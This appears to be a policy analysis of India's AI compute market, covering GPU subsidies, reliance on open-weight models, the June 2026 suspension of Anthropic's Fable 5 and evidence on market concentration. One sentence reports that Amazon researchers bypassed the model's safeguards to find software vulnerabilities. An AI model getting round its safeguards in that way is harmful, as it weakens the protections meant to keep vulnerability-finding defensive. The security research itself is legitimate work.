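The rules for applicants make the last two problems worse together, because startups that can't afford the full price wait longest. According to the Centre for Society and Policy, a request for up to 50 GPUs and 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for 26 days, can avoid the central committee if the applicant doesn't want a subsidy. Any request for a subsidy, however small, goes to the committee, which reviews applications in batches and can cover up to 40% of the cost.

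The terms don't suit many startups either. Kate told Singh that more than 60% of startups requesting access want GPUs for inference, and that leases last at most seven days. A startup can split an experiment into weekly pieces, but it can't promise a bank that a helpline will keep working if it doesn't know whether it will have a GPU the following week. A fine-tuning run that takes ten days would also outlast the lease.

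Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, raised two other complaints with Singh. He said that much of the hardware suits inference better than training advanced models, and that India hasn't yet worked out how to run shared computing reliably. The hardware complaint is hard to reconcile with the first round of bids, in which 12,896 of 18,693 GPUs, or 69%, were H100s. Later rounds may have added weaker chips, or researchers may be unable to get enough H100s in one place to train a large model.

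The government has responded mainly by helping the providers. It plans to add 10,000 GPUs, buy five years of time on them in advance and pass it on to applicants. Buying every hour at the average bid of about 115 rupees would cost around 5,000 crore rupees before any payments from users. That is more than the mission's whole compute budget of 4,563 crore. Providers would earn the same whether or not anyone used the chips, so they would have little reason to look for users. But the government would control the capacity for five years and could offer startups much longer leases.

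It also intends to let providers sell computing abroad at commercial rates. This would use idle chips but add no new Indian users. If foreign demand were strong enough, providers might choose a customer in Singapore paying the full price over a startup in Pune paying the lowest bid.

### Rhodium's study of the data-centre boom

On 27 October 2026 Ankit Tiwari and Reva Goujon published Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven*, which finds that India is building compute faster than it can use it. Companies have promised more than $300 billion for Indian data centres over the past year, and operating capacity is forecast to grow three- to sixfold within about three years. Yet Tiwari and Goujon call India's computing capacity "severely underutilized at home", even at subsidised prices.

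They attribute this to weak Indian demand for AI. The new data centres will mainly serve customers abroad, because American companies need more capacity than the United States can supply and India is a cheap place to build. Mumbai is the world's second-cheapest major data-centre hub to build in, after Shanghai. Electricity is a weaker attraction. Wholesale prices fell 16% in 2025, but surcharges keep industrial prices high, and in the second quarter of 2026 India wasted 11% of its solar power because the grid couldn't carry it.

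India also offers what Tiwari and Goujon call an "exceptionally generous" 20-year tax holiday, on top of state governments' concessions on land, power and duties. The 2026 Budget exempts foreign cloud companies until 2047 from Indian tax on sales to customers abroad served from Indian data centres. Without the exemption, using servers in India could expose part of the profits from those sales to Indian tax. Sales to Indian customers must go through an Indian reseller, which is not exempt. A foreign company therefore has a reason to build in India even if it expects few Indian customers.

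The columnist T.K. Arun wants the government to withdraw the tax holiday and spend the money on preparing Indian industry for AI-driven robots. He argues that the holiday gives favoured businesses a lot of public money for little public benefit. The amount depends on where companies would have built without it. The government loses tax revenue if a company would have built in Mumbai anyway, but not if it would otherwise have gone to Malaysia.

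The tax holiday helps explain why capacity is growing so fast. It can't explain why the subsidised chips sit idle, because IndiaAI had already signed up 34,381 GPUs for Indian users by July 2025, before the Budget.

Knight Frank, a property consultancy, reports that vacancy rates in India's main data-centre hubs were often below 10% in 2025 and that supply was under strain. This does not necessarily contradict the Rhodium study, because Knight Frank measures the space and power that data centres rent to other companies. A cloud provider that rents a hall and fills it with GPUs counts as occupying it, even if most of the GPUs are idle.

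### Whether idle chips mean that access is easy

IndiaAI had 20,000 GPUs that it had not assigned. Indian developers would probably have taken more of them if they had been desperate for any GPU, which supports The Dialogue's view that a shortage of providers isn't the main constraint. Unassigned GPUs would also be expected if most startups build applications, since many of those startups need only a few GPUs, or none if they pay for another company's model by the token.

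In October 2026 Business Standard published an official's complaint that Indians weren't using enough GPUs and, two weeks later, founders' complaints that they couldn't get any. Both complaints are plausible if the available GPUs don't reach or suit the companies that need them. Juspay is an established company and may not qualify for a subsidy meant for startups and researchers. CynLr, a robotics company that also reported long waits, buys industrial-grade chips, and a GPU in a distant data centre may not be able to replace one inside a robot.

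The Rhodium study therefore shows that India has spare computing capacity, but not that developers can get the computing they need. IndiaAI could test this by offering 2,000 idle GPUs on one-year leases at the current price and deciding on applications within a week. If startups took them, the old terms were the problem. If the chips stayed idle, IndiaAI could halve the price. If startups then took them, they had been short of money. If none did, Tiwari and Goujon would be right that demand is weak.

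Existing evidence indicates that affordability plays a larger part than the 74.5% suggests. The chips are idle partly because users can't afford them, even at some of the lowest prices in the world. Most inference bills rise with use, so a startup may also find compute less affordable as it gains customers, unless it can raise its own prices.

Some of this problem may go away on its own. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that computing gets cheaper every year without public money, so the subsidy mostly speeds India up by a few years. He would rather spend on data. He is right about the long-run cost of a given AI ability, but startups have to pay this year's prices and may run out of cash before prices fall. Lalwani told Business Standard that AI subscriptions now include a fifth of the use they did at their peak, and CynLr's founder said the price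 of industrial chips sometimes changes by a factor of two or three.

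## Reliance on open-source tools and models

Free open-source software and models can save money for startups on tight budgets. In The Dialogue's survey, 96.2% of AI developers rely on open-source tools, and over 79% see open-source models as at least a partial substitute for proprietary ones. The substitution figure is more useful for judging competition, since almost everyone who builds AI uses open-source tools, but its significance depends on what "partial" means.

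### Why almost everyone uses open-source tools

Most AI developers write in Python, an open-source programming language, and run their programs on Linux, an open-source operating system. To train or run a model, they typically use PyTorch, an open-source library that Facebook released in 2017. It contains ready-made code for the calculations inside a neural network, so a developer can define a small model in a few dozen lines and run it on a GPU without writing code for the chip itself.

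Companies that buy all their AI from somebody else also use open-source tools. A startup that pays OpenAI to answer every customer's question probably writes its program in Python, and OpenAI's library for sending the questions is open source. The founder could truthfully say that the company relies on open-source tools, yet it would have nothing to sell if OpenAI closed its account. If 106 developers answered the question, four did not report relying on such tools, which is surprising because even companies like this one use them.

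Open-source tools can also depend on proprietary ones. PyTorch runs on chips from several makers, but most developers use it on Nvidia chips with CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary platform.

The press accounts differ on what the 96.2% covers. Rediff applies it to "open-source AI", which readers could easily take to mean models. Free Press Journal reports that the survey asked about reliance on open-source tools, and asked separately whether open-source models could replace proprietary ones. The second account is more precise and probably right. If so, neither account shows how many developers have an open-weight model in their product. The CCI's finding, cited by Carnegie Endowment, that 76% of startups build on open-source technologies is ambiguous in the same way.

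Models also differ in how open they are. The *Policy Brief on Open source AI in India* (2026), published by Germany's development ministry (BMZ), distinguishes between openness of data, code and weights. Without the data, a developer can't check what a model was trained on.

### What a partial substitute replaces

If 106 developers answered, about 84 see open-source models as what Singh calls a "full or partial substitute". Suppose one of them is a startup that runs a telephone helpline for banks on a proprietary model costing 4 lakh rupees a month. An open-weight model answers questions about balances and branch hours just as well, but it makes too many mistakes when a customer disputes a payment. The startup can move the easy calls, which are 80% of the total, but disputes take longer and account for half of the bill. It would still pay 2 lakh a month for the proprietary model, and if the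 model's owner doubled the price, the bill would return to 4 lakh.

Open models can restrain the prices of proprietary ones even if they can only replace them for easy work. If a company charged the same rate for all work, doubling it would drive away the easy work of customers who could use open models for it. But AI companies usually sell cheap models for easy work and expensive ones for hard work, so they can keep the cheap models competitive with open ones and charge more for the others. The 79% figure is therefore better evidence of competition for routine tasks than for difficult ones.

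The share also measures opinion, so it may include developers who consider an open model good enough but keep paying for a proprietary one because switching would take a month.

### Renting answers or running the model

A startup building a Tamil helpline could pay for a proprietary model by the token or run an open-weight model on rented GPUs. The proprietary model is cheaper at first because the startup pays nothing until customers call. At launch, Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026). A call that uses 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost 5.5 cents, or about 5 rupees at 90 rupees to the dollar. Many proprietary models are far cheaper, so the table also includes one at a tenth of that price.

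Running a model costs about the same whether it handles one call or many. The table's estimates are based on eight H100 GPUs and half the time of an engineer earning 30 lakh rupees a year, with the GPUs priced at either the subsidised 92 rupees an hour or an illustrative commercial rate of 250.

| Price of the proprietary model | GPU price per hour | Calls a month above which self-hosting is cheaper |
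|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 rupees a call | 92 rupees | About 130,000 |
| 5 rupees a call | 250 rupees | About 320,000 |
| 0.5 rupees a call | 92 rupees | About 1.3 million |
| 0.5 rupees a call | 250 rupees | About 3.2 million |

A new startup is unlikely to have 130,000 calls a month, and the subsidised GPUs come on leases too short for a helpline that must run every day. Self-hosting therefore tends to save money only for companies that already have many customers or that need only a small model on one or two chips. The largest open models may not fit on eight H100s. Those chips have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, and a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

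Quality can matter more than the computing bill. Suppose the proprietary model resolves 90% of calls and the open one 85%, and a human who takes over a failed call costs 20 rupees. The open model then costs an extra rupee per call on average, which would cancel its savings over the cheaper proprietary model at any call volume.

**Performance in Indian languages** is hard to predict from general test scores. Many models split Tamil into more tokens than equivalent English text, which makes each call slower and more expensive. A startup with a model's weights can fine-tune it on its own Tamil calls and keep the result. It may do better still with an Indian model. Yadav (2026) points out in *The fable lesson* that such models don't need to beat the best AI on difficult reasoning, as long as they work in places such as farms, classrooms and welfare offices. The only reliable test is to run each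 candidate on a few hundred real calls and have Tamil speakers mark the answers.

Self-hosting is better for **privacy** because queries don't go to the model's developer. This is true of Chinese models too. The weights are a file of numbers, so a company that runs them on its own server in Mumbai sends no data to China unless the surrounding software does. But a startup that uses the developer's website or app sends its data there.

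**Maintenance** is easier with a proprietary model because its owner keeps the servers running, fixes security problems and releases improvements, though the owner may also retire an old version that a customer's product relies on. A startup that hosts its own open-weight model can keep the same version for years but needs engineers to look after it, so these models help least where engineers are scarcest. Half of the surveyed developers already call talent a significant barrier.

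Many startups will choose a third option and pay another company to host an open-weight model. They pay by the token, need no GPUs, and can switch hosts without changing the model. Open weights help competition most here, because several hosts can sell the same product and the cheapest will attract customers. But the startups' prompts and the model's answers pass through the host's computers. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan write that underground marketplaces sell prompts and answers taken from inference providers, reportedly for about $1,000 per terabyte, and that this data can include login tokens and the internet addresses of core banking systems. They also write that India has no mature security standard for these providers. A bank's lawyers might reasonably prefer a well-known proprietary vendor to an unknown host of an open model.

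### How far open models lag

The opinion article *Let's make China work for us, securely* (July 2026) estimated that Chinese open-weight models were roughly eight months behind Anthropic's best. It added that this estimate was changing fast, because Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 on some coding benchmarks.

If open models lag the best closed ones by eight months, a startup whose Tamil helpline ran well on the best closed model eight months ago could probably run it on an open one today. A startup that sells legal research is worse off, because customers will compare its product with rival products that use the newest models. Kimi K3's coding scores suggest the gap is much smaller for some tasks than for others.

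The lag of open models grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better one, then falls suddenly. The developers surveyed by The Dialogue answered before 19 August, so their views on substitution are about older models. If the gap has narrowed since, more than 79% might now consider open models at least a partial substitute.

An Indian company that refuses to use Chinese models, or whose customers refuse, can choose from only some of the available open models and may have to accept a weaker one.

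### China's hold on future models

Although Moonshot AI can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, it can stop publishing the weights of new ones, and the Chinese government could require it to.

If China imposed export controls on AI models, the effect in India would depend on how the rules were worded. Rules that exempted models already released would let Indian startups keep using the ones they have. New open releases might still need a licence, which officials could refuse even if the licence were a simple one.

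For now, China is promoting its open models abroad. In September 2026, President Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI zone for the BRICS countries at their summit in New Delhi. The joint declaration did not adopt it, according to the research blog AIthropology Lab. India had used its own AI summit to propose a path between Washington and Beijing, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026). China could make an offer like Xi's and still hold back its most advanced models while other countries build on the older ones.

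Some Americans want to give India an alternative to Chinese open-weight models. Thakker (2026), in *Distillation Under TRUST*, argues that these models are gaining popularity in the Global South and proposes a US–India arrangement for distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. India would get capable models that it could run itself, but it would still need American consent to distil each new generation.

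### The dispute over Sarvam

In November 2026, critics criticized Sarvam AI's plan to host open-weight models, several of them Chinese, for customers. They questioned whether a company with preferential access to public computing should build a business around foreign models.

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan consider the question legitimate but put more of the blame on government policy. They cite a ThePrint analysis that found foundation model builders had received about 1,058 crore of the 1,275 crore rupees in committed computing subsidies, or 83%. They think India has subsidised a few favoured companies without creating the wider industry that would make them viable, and that Sarvam's commercial choices reflect this.

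If Sarvam trained its Indian models on the subsidised GPUs and rents others at full price to host the new service, taxpayers aren't paying for anyone to use Chinese models. If it hosts the service on subsidised GPUs, it has an advantage over Indian hosts that pay the market rate, and those hosts have good reason to complain.

Sarvam's plan also conflicts awkwardly with what its co-founder Vivek Raghavan said the same month. He said that India exports data and imports intelligence, much as it once exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth, and that it must avoid becoming a "digital colony" (Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026)). Hosting Kimi in India keeps the data and part of the revenue at home, but the intelligence is still imported. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, has been more relaxed about this and wants India to be the world's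 "use-case capital" for AI (Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026)), so the plan is consistent with his view.

For an Indian startup that only needs a good model, the plan is mostly beneficial. The startup would have an additional host in India and could switch to another if Sarvam raised its prices.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5

Dependence on closed models became an immediate concern in India in June 2026. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to the company's *Statement on the US government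 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Indian commentators have sometimes left this out. Yadav, for example, accurately describes an order to block foreign users but doesn't mention that American customers also lost access.

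The government acted after Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that other available models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, after an interruption of about 19 days, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 returned only for a group of approved American organisations, as ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports.

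The direct damage in India seems to have been small. On 13 June, *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026) reported no direct impact yet, though Yadav reports that Saket Dandotia, founder of the Indian startup Onetab.ai, did see an effect on his business. But Fable 5 was only three days old, so few companies can have built much on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. According to Digital Applied, Anthropic's Claude app switched users to an older model, Opus 4.8, while programs that called Fable 5 directly got error messages. A startup with such a program had to switch it to another model and check that the answers were still good enough.

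An order that covered all of Anthropic's models would have been far more serious, because Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, has agreed to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees. More such restrictions may follow. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its security commitments. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request that month.

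Indians drew different lessons from the shutdown. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, reports calls to embrace open-source models and proposals for a $5 billion annual fund to build Indian AI. At 90 rupees to the dollar, the fund would cost 45,000 crore rupees a year, more than four times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget. Yadav would rather use the size of India's market to bargain and spread purchases over several countries. Dandotia said diversification would give India more time but would not make it independent.

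Open weights would have helped with this problem, because a copy of Kimi on a server in Chennai would have kept working on 13 June. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* therefore suggests that businesses consider open models they can own, or avoid the newest models.

### Lower barriers, different suppliers

There is a strong case that open source lowers entry barriers for companies that build applications. They can start with free tools and a free model, adapt the model to their customers, and change hosts if the price rises. The Linux Foundation reached the same conclusion in its research on Indian startups and small businesses. The foundation promotes open source, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasons above are simple and don't depend on its research.

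The opposing view is that India is only swapping American suppliers for Chinese ones. In *India Risks Permanent Dependence On Foreign AI Tools*, Kanchwala reports a warning from the brokerage Bernstein that India risks permanent dependence on foreign AI unless it develops its own large models. *Let’s make China work for us, securely* argues that the two kinds of dependence differ in what a supplier can do. The table separates a supplier's power to cut off a current product from its power to withhold future ones.

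| How a startup gets its model | Who could cut it off today | Who could withhold the next version |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a foreign company for a proprietary model | That company or its government | The same company or government |
| Pays an Indian host for a Chinese open-weight model | The host, though another may offer the same model | The Chinese developer, or perhaps its government |
| Runs a Chinese open-weight model on rented GPUs | The cloud provider | The Chinese developer, or perhaps its government |

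If a startup builds on an open-weight model and loses access to new versions, its product keeps working and it has months or years to find another supplier. A startup that uses a proprietary model may lose access without notice. Open-weight models therefore give startups a more secure supply, although both kinds leave them dependent on foreign developers for progress.

Open weights don't remove two risks. A Chinese model in an Indian data centre most likely runs on American chips, so the startup still depends on the United States for hardware. The Indian government could also restrict Chinese models, just as it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020. A bank that had to comply would drop the startup's helpline even if it worked well.

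Free models also make business harder for companies that want to sell their own. An Indian developer that spends 100 crore rupees on training has to compete with Kimi, which anyone can download for free, so its model needs to be clearly better at something customers will pay for, such as spoken Tamil. Few Indian AI startups build foundation models, so a survey of developers will mostly record the benefits of free models. But free models make it harder to finance the few companies that could one day replace the foreign suppliers.

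## Whether the survey rules out market concentration as a constraint

Most developers in The Dialogue's survey see enough choice among compute providers and consider open-source models at least a partial substitute for proprietary ones. They say they are held back by scarce staff, customer adoption and, among data problems, a lack of standards. The Dialogue infers that market concentration isn't the main constraint on the sector.

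That inference could fail for two reasons. A developer may be able to choose from ten cloud providers even if three of them make most of the sales, or if all ten buy their chips from one company. And a founder who complains about the price of computing may be describing an effect of concentration without calling it that.

### Market shares, conduct and complaints

Market shares, harmful conduct and perceived barriers can each change without the others changing. If a dominant cloud company starts overcharging the startups it competes with, its conduct becomes harmful but its market share may stay the same. The startups can't see what other customers pay, so in a survey they may say only that computing is expensive. Complaints about price can also be common in an unconcentrated market, for example if twenty small cloud companies with 5% each all charge more than a new startup can pay.

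People who write about India's cloud market more often quote the combined share of the top three than the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of squared percentage shares. The combined share can hide a lot. In both of these invented markets, three leaders hold 65% and 35 small rivals have 1% each:

| Leaders' shares | Top three together | Index |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30%, 20% and 15% | 65% | 900 + 400 + 225 + 35 = 1,560 |
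| 45%, 10% and 10% | 65% | 2,025 + 100 + 100 + 35 = 2,260 |

The US merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, so the same 65% may or may not count as highly concentrated. The difference matters to customers because those unhappy with a leader that has 45% can turn only to much smaller firms, which may not have the capacity to take them all.

### Three cloud companies with 65%

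The main source on market shares in India is *Artificial Intelligence and Competition*, a market study that the Competition Commission of India released on 6 October 2025, according to Mondaq. The Management Development Institute, a business school in Gurgaon, gathered the data.

Critics often quote the study as showing that three firms control about 65% of compute. The sum is right. In 2024 Amazon Web Services had 32.6% of the Indian cloud services market, Microsoft Azure 20.8% and Google Cloud 11.5%, a total of 64.9%. These three contribute about 1,628 to the index. Many other vendors share the remaining 35.1%, and if none of them is larger than Google, they add at most about 397. The index is therefore between about 1,630 and 2,025, which is either close to the American threshold or a little above it.

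But the 65% covers cloud services of every kind, including storage and ordinary websites. The market for renting GPUs could be quite different, especially since the government began subsidising Indian providers. The figure also comes from Market Research Future, a company that sells market reports, not from the CCI's own survey.

The study gives firms' shares of two other markets. The ranges in the table assume that no unnamed firm is larger than the smallest named one.

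| Market | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---:|
| Cloud services, India | AWS 32.6%, Microsoft 20.8%, Google 11.5% | 1,630–2,025 |
| Datasets for AI, India | Appen 23.4%, AWS 19.2%, Google 15.3%, Microsoft 11.3%, Scale AI 9.4% | 1,370–1,550 |
| GPUs, worldwide | Nvidia 88% | At least 7,740 |

The dataset market looks the least concentrated, and its leader, Appen, is a training data specialist, not a cloud company. However, these shares count only data that is sold. Google does not sell what it learns from its own users, which may be the data a startup would most want.

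Nvidia's 88% share is far more extreme. Abhineet Nayyar, a researcher at the Bengaluru non-profit IT for Change, describes it as Nvidia's share in India, but the CCI's chart shows the global market. The CCI took the number from XDA, a consumer technology site, so it may refer to graphics cards for personal computers rather than data-centre chips. Nobody seriously doubts that Nvidia also leads in data-centre chips, but its exact share is uncertain.

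Concentration in chips can raise a developer's costs even if cloud providers compete fiercely. In the earlier example, a GPU bought for 30 lakh rupees and run constantly for five years cost about 91 rupees an hour. If stronger competition between chip makers cut the price to an illustrative 18 lakh, the cost would fall to 64 rupees. Without that competition, every cloud provider would have to recover the extra 27 rupees an hour, so a developer couldn't avoid it by switching. The fact that 74.5% see enough choice among compute providers is therefore very weak evidence about competition in chips.

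### What startups told the CCI

The CCI's study had 106 respondents: 50 AI developers and startups, 30 businesses that use AI, 11 experts in competition law, five suppliers of inputs such as data and cloud services, five AI platforms, four investors and one industry association. The Dialogue's survey probably also had 106 respondents who were developers.

Most of the percentages for startups don't fit 50 answers but do fit 41, so about nine of the developers probably skipped the survey questions. The 41 is an inference, as are the counts below. The CCI asked which barriers startups and smaller companies face when they try to compete with established firms:

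| Barrier to entry | Share of startups | Startups out of 41 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Availability of data (quality or quantity) | 68% | 28 |
| Cost of cloud services | 61% | 25 |
| Availability of talent | 61% | 25 |
| Cost of computing facilities | 59% | 24 |
| Access to funding | 56% | 23 |
| Cost of data | 39% | 16 |
| Access to computing hardware | 34% | 14 |
| Access to cloud services | 29% | 12 |
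| Technological complexity | 24% | 10 |
| Vendors' intellectual property | 12% | 5 |

Only five more startups chose the most common barrier than the fifth most common, so the order of the top five means little. The list of barriers also has no option such as "dominance of large firms". A startup that considered this the biggest barrier could only tick one of its possible effects, such as the cost of cloud services.

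The CCI also asked separately about data, talent and funding. Only 10% said data was easily available, while 36% said it wasn't, 31% described access as restricted and 20% said they needed permission. Since 73% trained models on open data, the complaint is mostly about data that companies and institutions don't share.

In the survey, 81% of startups said skilled people were either not easily available (66%) or rarely available (15%), but only 61% called talent a barrier to entry. This 20-point gap between the same startups' answers to two questions about the same shortage is a good reason not to rely heavily on The Dialogue's 47.2% figure.

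Funding was also short. Among respondents, 83% had put their own money into the business and 44% had angel investors (wealthy individuals who back young companies), but only 15% had support from government schemes. When asked about the next round of funding, 63% said it was rarely or not easily available, and 16% said they could get it.

About 67% of the surveyed startups build applications, 20% work on data, 10% provide computing infrastructure and 3% develop foundation models. At most 50 startups answered, so the 3% is a single company. Nayyar quotes the 3% as if it described all Indian startups. It is consistent with few Indian startups training large models, but it can't show whether the true share is 1% or 10%.

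**Competition concerns** were the subject of another question, and the answers come closer than anything in the press accounts of The Dialogue's survey to measuring how many developers worry about exclusion:

| Concern about the adoption of AI | Share of startups |
|---|---:|
| Collusion helped by AI | 37% |
| Price discrimination | 32% |
| New or higher entry barriers | 22% |
| Predatory pricing | 22% |
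| Reduced choice | 15% |
| Reduced transparency | 15% |
| Entrenchment of dominance | 7% |
| Exclusionary practices | 5% |

The last two rows support The Dialogue less strongly than they first appear to. Only about three of the 41 startups mentioned entrenched dominance and two mentioned exclusionary practices. Even if the 41 were a random sample, the true share worried about entrenched dominance could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

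The 5% also depends on what the startups thought "exclusionary practices" meant. Elsewhere in the study, the Competition Commission of India lists predatory pricing, or selling below cost to drive out rivals, as a form of exclusionary conduct. By that definition, at least 22% of the startups named an exclusionary practice. The question was also about problems that may come from adopting AI, and the two most common answers, collusion and price discrimination, are things a shop or an airline could do with pricing software. A startup with a grievance against its cloud provider may not have thought to mention it here.

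In interviews, some startups complained about discriminatory practices and large firms' control of data, while others warned against too much regulation. Startups said their credit agreements with suppliers such as AWS and Microsoft are usually standard, whereas they have to negotiate with their own customers. The suppliers also rank partners as "gold" or "platinum", partly by how much business they bring. If a higher rank brings better terms, a startup has a reason to buy everything from one cloud, even though its contract doesn't forbid using another.

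The AI platforms were more reassuring. They said their cloud agreements weren't exclusive and described a customer that had replaced its main provider, but even they named exclusive supply agreements as a possible danger. The study contains real evidence of unequal bargaining power and some evidence of switching, but its discussion of exclusion in AI markets is mostly about what large firms could do rather than what they have done.

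### The two surveys side by side

The CCI's study and The Dialogue's survey made very different headlines. About two weeks after the CCI published, an editorial in Business Standard warned that the leading cloud and chip companies' control "risks monopolistic outcomes". Ten months later, the news from The Dialogue was that talent and data mattered more than concentration. The developers' answers are much more alike:

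| Topic | The Dialogue, 2026 | CCI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | 47.2% call it a significant barrier | 61% call it a barrier to entry |
| Main data problem | 63.2% name standardisation as the biggest | 68% name quality or quantity as a barrier |
| Easy access to data | 15% (government datasets) | 10% (data in general) |
| Access to computing | 25.5% don't report enough choice of providers | 29% call access to cloud services a barrier |
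| Cost of computing | Flagged as a concern, with no percentage in the press | 61% (cloud services), 59% (computing facilities) |
| Open source | 96.2% rely on open-source tools | 76% build on open-source technologies |
| Funding | No percentage in the press | 56% call it a barrier |
| Exclusionary practices | No percentage in the press | 5% name them as a concern |

The 14-point gap on talent could be due to chance. With samples of about 106 and 41, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 18 points even if both samples were random. The gap could also arise because the CCI asked about startups in general, and people may tick more boxes for an industry than for their own company.

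The two surveys agree closely on access to computing. Roughly a quarter of developers in one and three in ten in the other have a problem getting it, so The Dialogue has good support for its claim that most existing developers can find a provider.

In the CCI's survey, startups named the cost of cloud services as a barrier twice as often as access to them, and exactly as often as talent. If The Dialogue's list of barriers had no item for the cost of computing, its finding that talent came joint first could be correct but miss an equally common barrier.

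High computing costs are evidence of market concentration only if weak competition helps cause them. The CCI suggests that startups pay more because they lack competitive alternatives to the global cloud companies. But GPUs would be expensive to buy and run in any market, and a startup with little revenue would struggle to pay even a provider that made no profit. To tell these explanations apart, the CCI would need to compare providers' prices with their costs, which neither survey did.

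Even a modest markup could substantially reduce a startup's profit. The helpline startup, for example, spends 40,000 rupees a month on computing and makes a profit of 10,000. If a tenth of its computing bill is due to a supplier's market power, competition would raise that profit to 14,000. The founder would probably never learn this, and in a survey would complain about cost or about being unable to afford an engineer.

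In explaining the data complaints, the CCI emphasises that large corporations control much of the best data, while The Dialogue emphasises formats and standards. Both can be right about different startups. A startup that forecasts harvests needs consistently formatted government data, while one that detects payment fraud needs transaction records that a few large companies hold. A survey could distinguish these two problems by asking each developer which dataset it most needs and who has it.

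### What startups don't attempt

Nayyar argues that the harm from concentration can be seen in what Indian startups build. A few foreign companies control chips, cloud and data, which makes those layers very hard to enter, so most startups settle for building applications. On this view, developers seem content with their suppliers because those who would have competed with the suppliers either built something else or are missing from the survey, which covers only surviving firms.

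In *The Case for Digital Competition Law in India* (The India Forum, 2026), a longer version of his article, he names practices that could further entrench the large firms: compulsory bundles of AI services, deep discounts on models, and limits on how well one company's cloud works with another's. He also cites the CCI's investigation of Google's contracts with phone makers, which he says revealed exclusive deals and forced bundling of Google's apps with Android. That case is evidence that a large technology firm has used such methods in India, though in the phone market, not in AI.

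The argument explains why a survey of application developers could miss the problem, but it's less convincing on why India has so few model developers. Nvidia and the same three cloud companies also lead in the United States, yet many startups there have trained large models. Something else must differ between the two countries, and the obvious candidate is money. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to CCIA (2026), a technology trade association. *AI Markets and Competition in India*, a report by Malik, Jain and colleagues for the Delhi think tank ICRIER, puts cumulative AI investment in India at $2.25 billion by August 2024. The two totals may not cover the same things, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

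Capital isn't entirely separate from concentration, since investors may refuse to fund a company that would have to compete with Google. Someone could test this by asking Indian venture capitalists why they turned down startups that wanted to train models. If they mostly mention large rivals, that would support Nayyar's argument. If they mention the cost of training or the lack of paying customers, India would have few model developers even in a less concentrated market.

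Nayyar criticises the CCI for treating shortages of skilled staff, funding and training data as competition problems, and concedes that many of them "have little to do with competition". His view of these barriers is close to The Dialogue's, but he thinks they distract from concentration, while The Dialogue takes their prominence as a sign that concentration matters less.

Malik and colleagues find that market power is often concentrated in certain layers, but they also cite new companies such as Anthropic and Perplexity as proof that dominance isn't inevitable. They worry most about partnerships between large technology companies and AI startups. They compare these deals to "reverse killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a business instead of building its own competing product. If a cloud company had planned to train a Tamil speech model but instead invested in a startup that already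 had one, customers would have one supplier where they might have had two. Developers wouldn't notice the missing product, so a survey would be unlikely to pick this up.

Their information ends in September 2024, before much of the recent rise of Chinese open-weight models, and their funding came from Prosus, a large internet company. Küsters and Kullas (2026) reviewed the European debate in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* and still called compute the most significant bottleneck, despite a dramatic increase in the use of open, efficient models. Free models have evidently made the layer above compute easier to enter, but not the compute layer itself.

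### The case that AI markets are competitive

Google's *Powering India's AI ambition*, a reply to the CCI's study, describes a competitive market in which developers can choose between infrastructure providers, "from indigenous players like Utho and DigitalOcean to global ones". DigitalOcean is actually American. Both companies are among the vendors that share the 35.1% of the cloud market outside the top three, so they are real alternatives, but naming them doesn't show how many startups could switch to them.

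Google also said that access to talent, data and compute was growing, and that the same observation appeared in the CCI's study. Access may well be growing, but in that study's survey 81% of startups had trouble finding skilled people and only 10% found data easily available. Google's other evidence is that the number of Indian startups working on generative AI rose by more than 260% between January and June 2024. But most startups build applications, so their number can grow quickly even if the cloud and chip markets are highly concentrated.

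CCIA, which has Google and Amazon among its members, published a more detailed defence in November 2026. The consultancy RBB Economics wrote the study, which concludes that the evidence is consistent with effective competition. CCIA highlights these findings:

- A million tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 cost about $20 in late 2022 and only about $0.40 at the end of 2025.
- The top place on a coding leaderboard changed hands 13 times in 22 months.
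- 78% of companies use at least two families of models, and 59% use at least three.
- Startups earned about 63% of the revenue from AI applications in 2025, up from 36% a year earlier.
- The three largest US developers' combined share of use on one gateway, a service that gives programmers access to many models, fell from about 72% to 29% in the year to June 2026.

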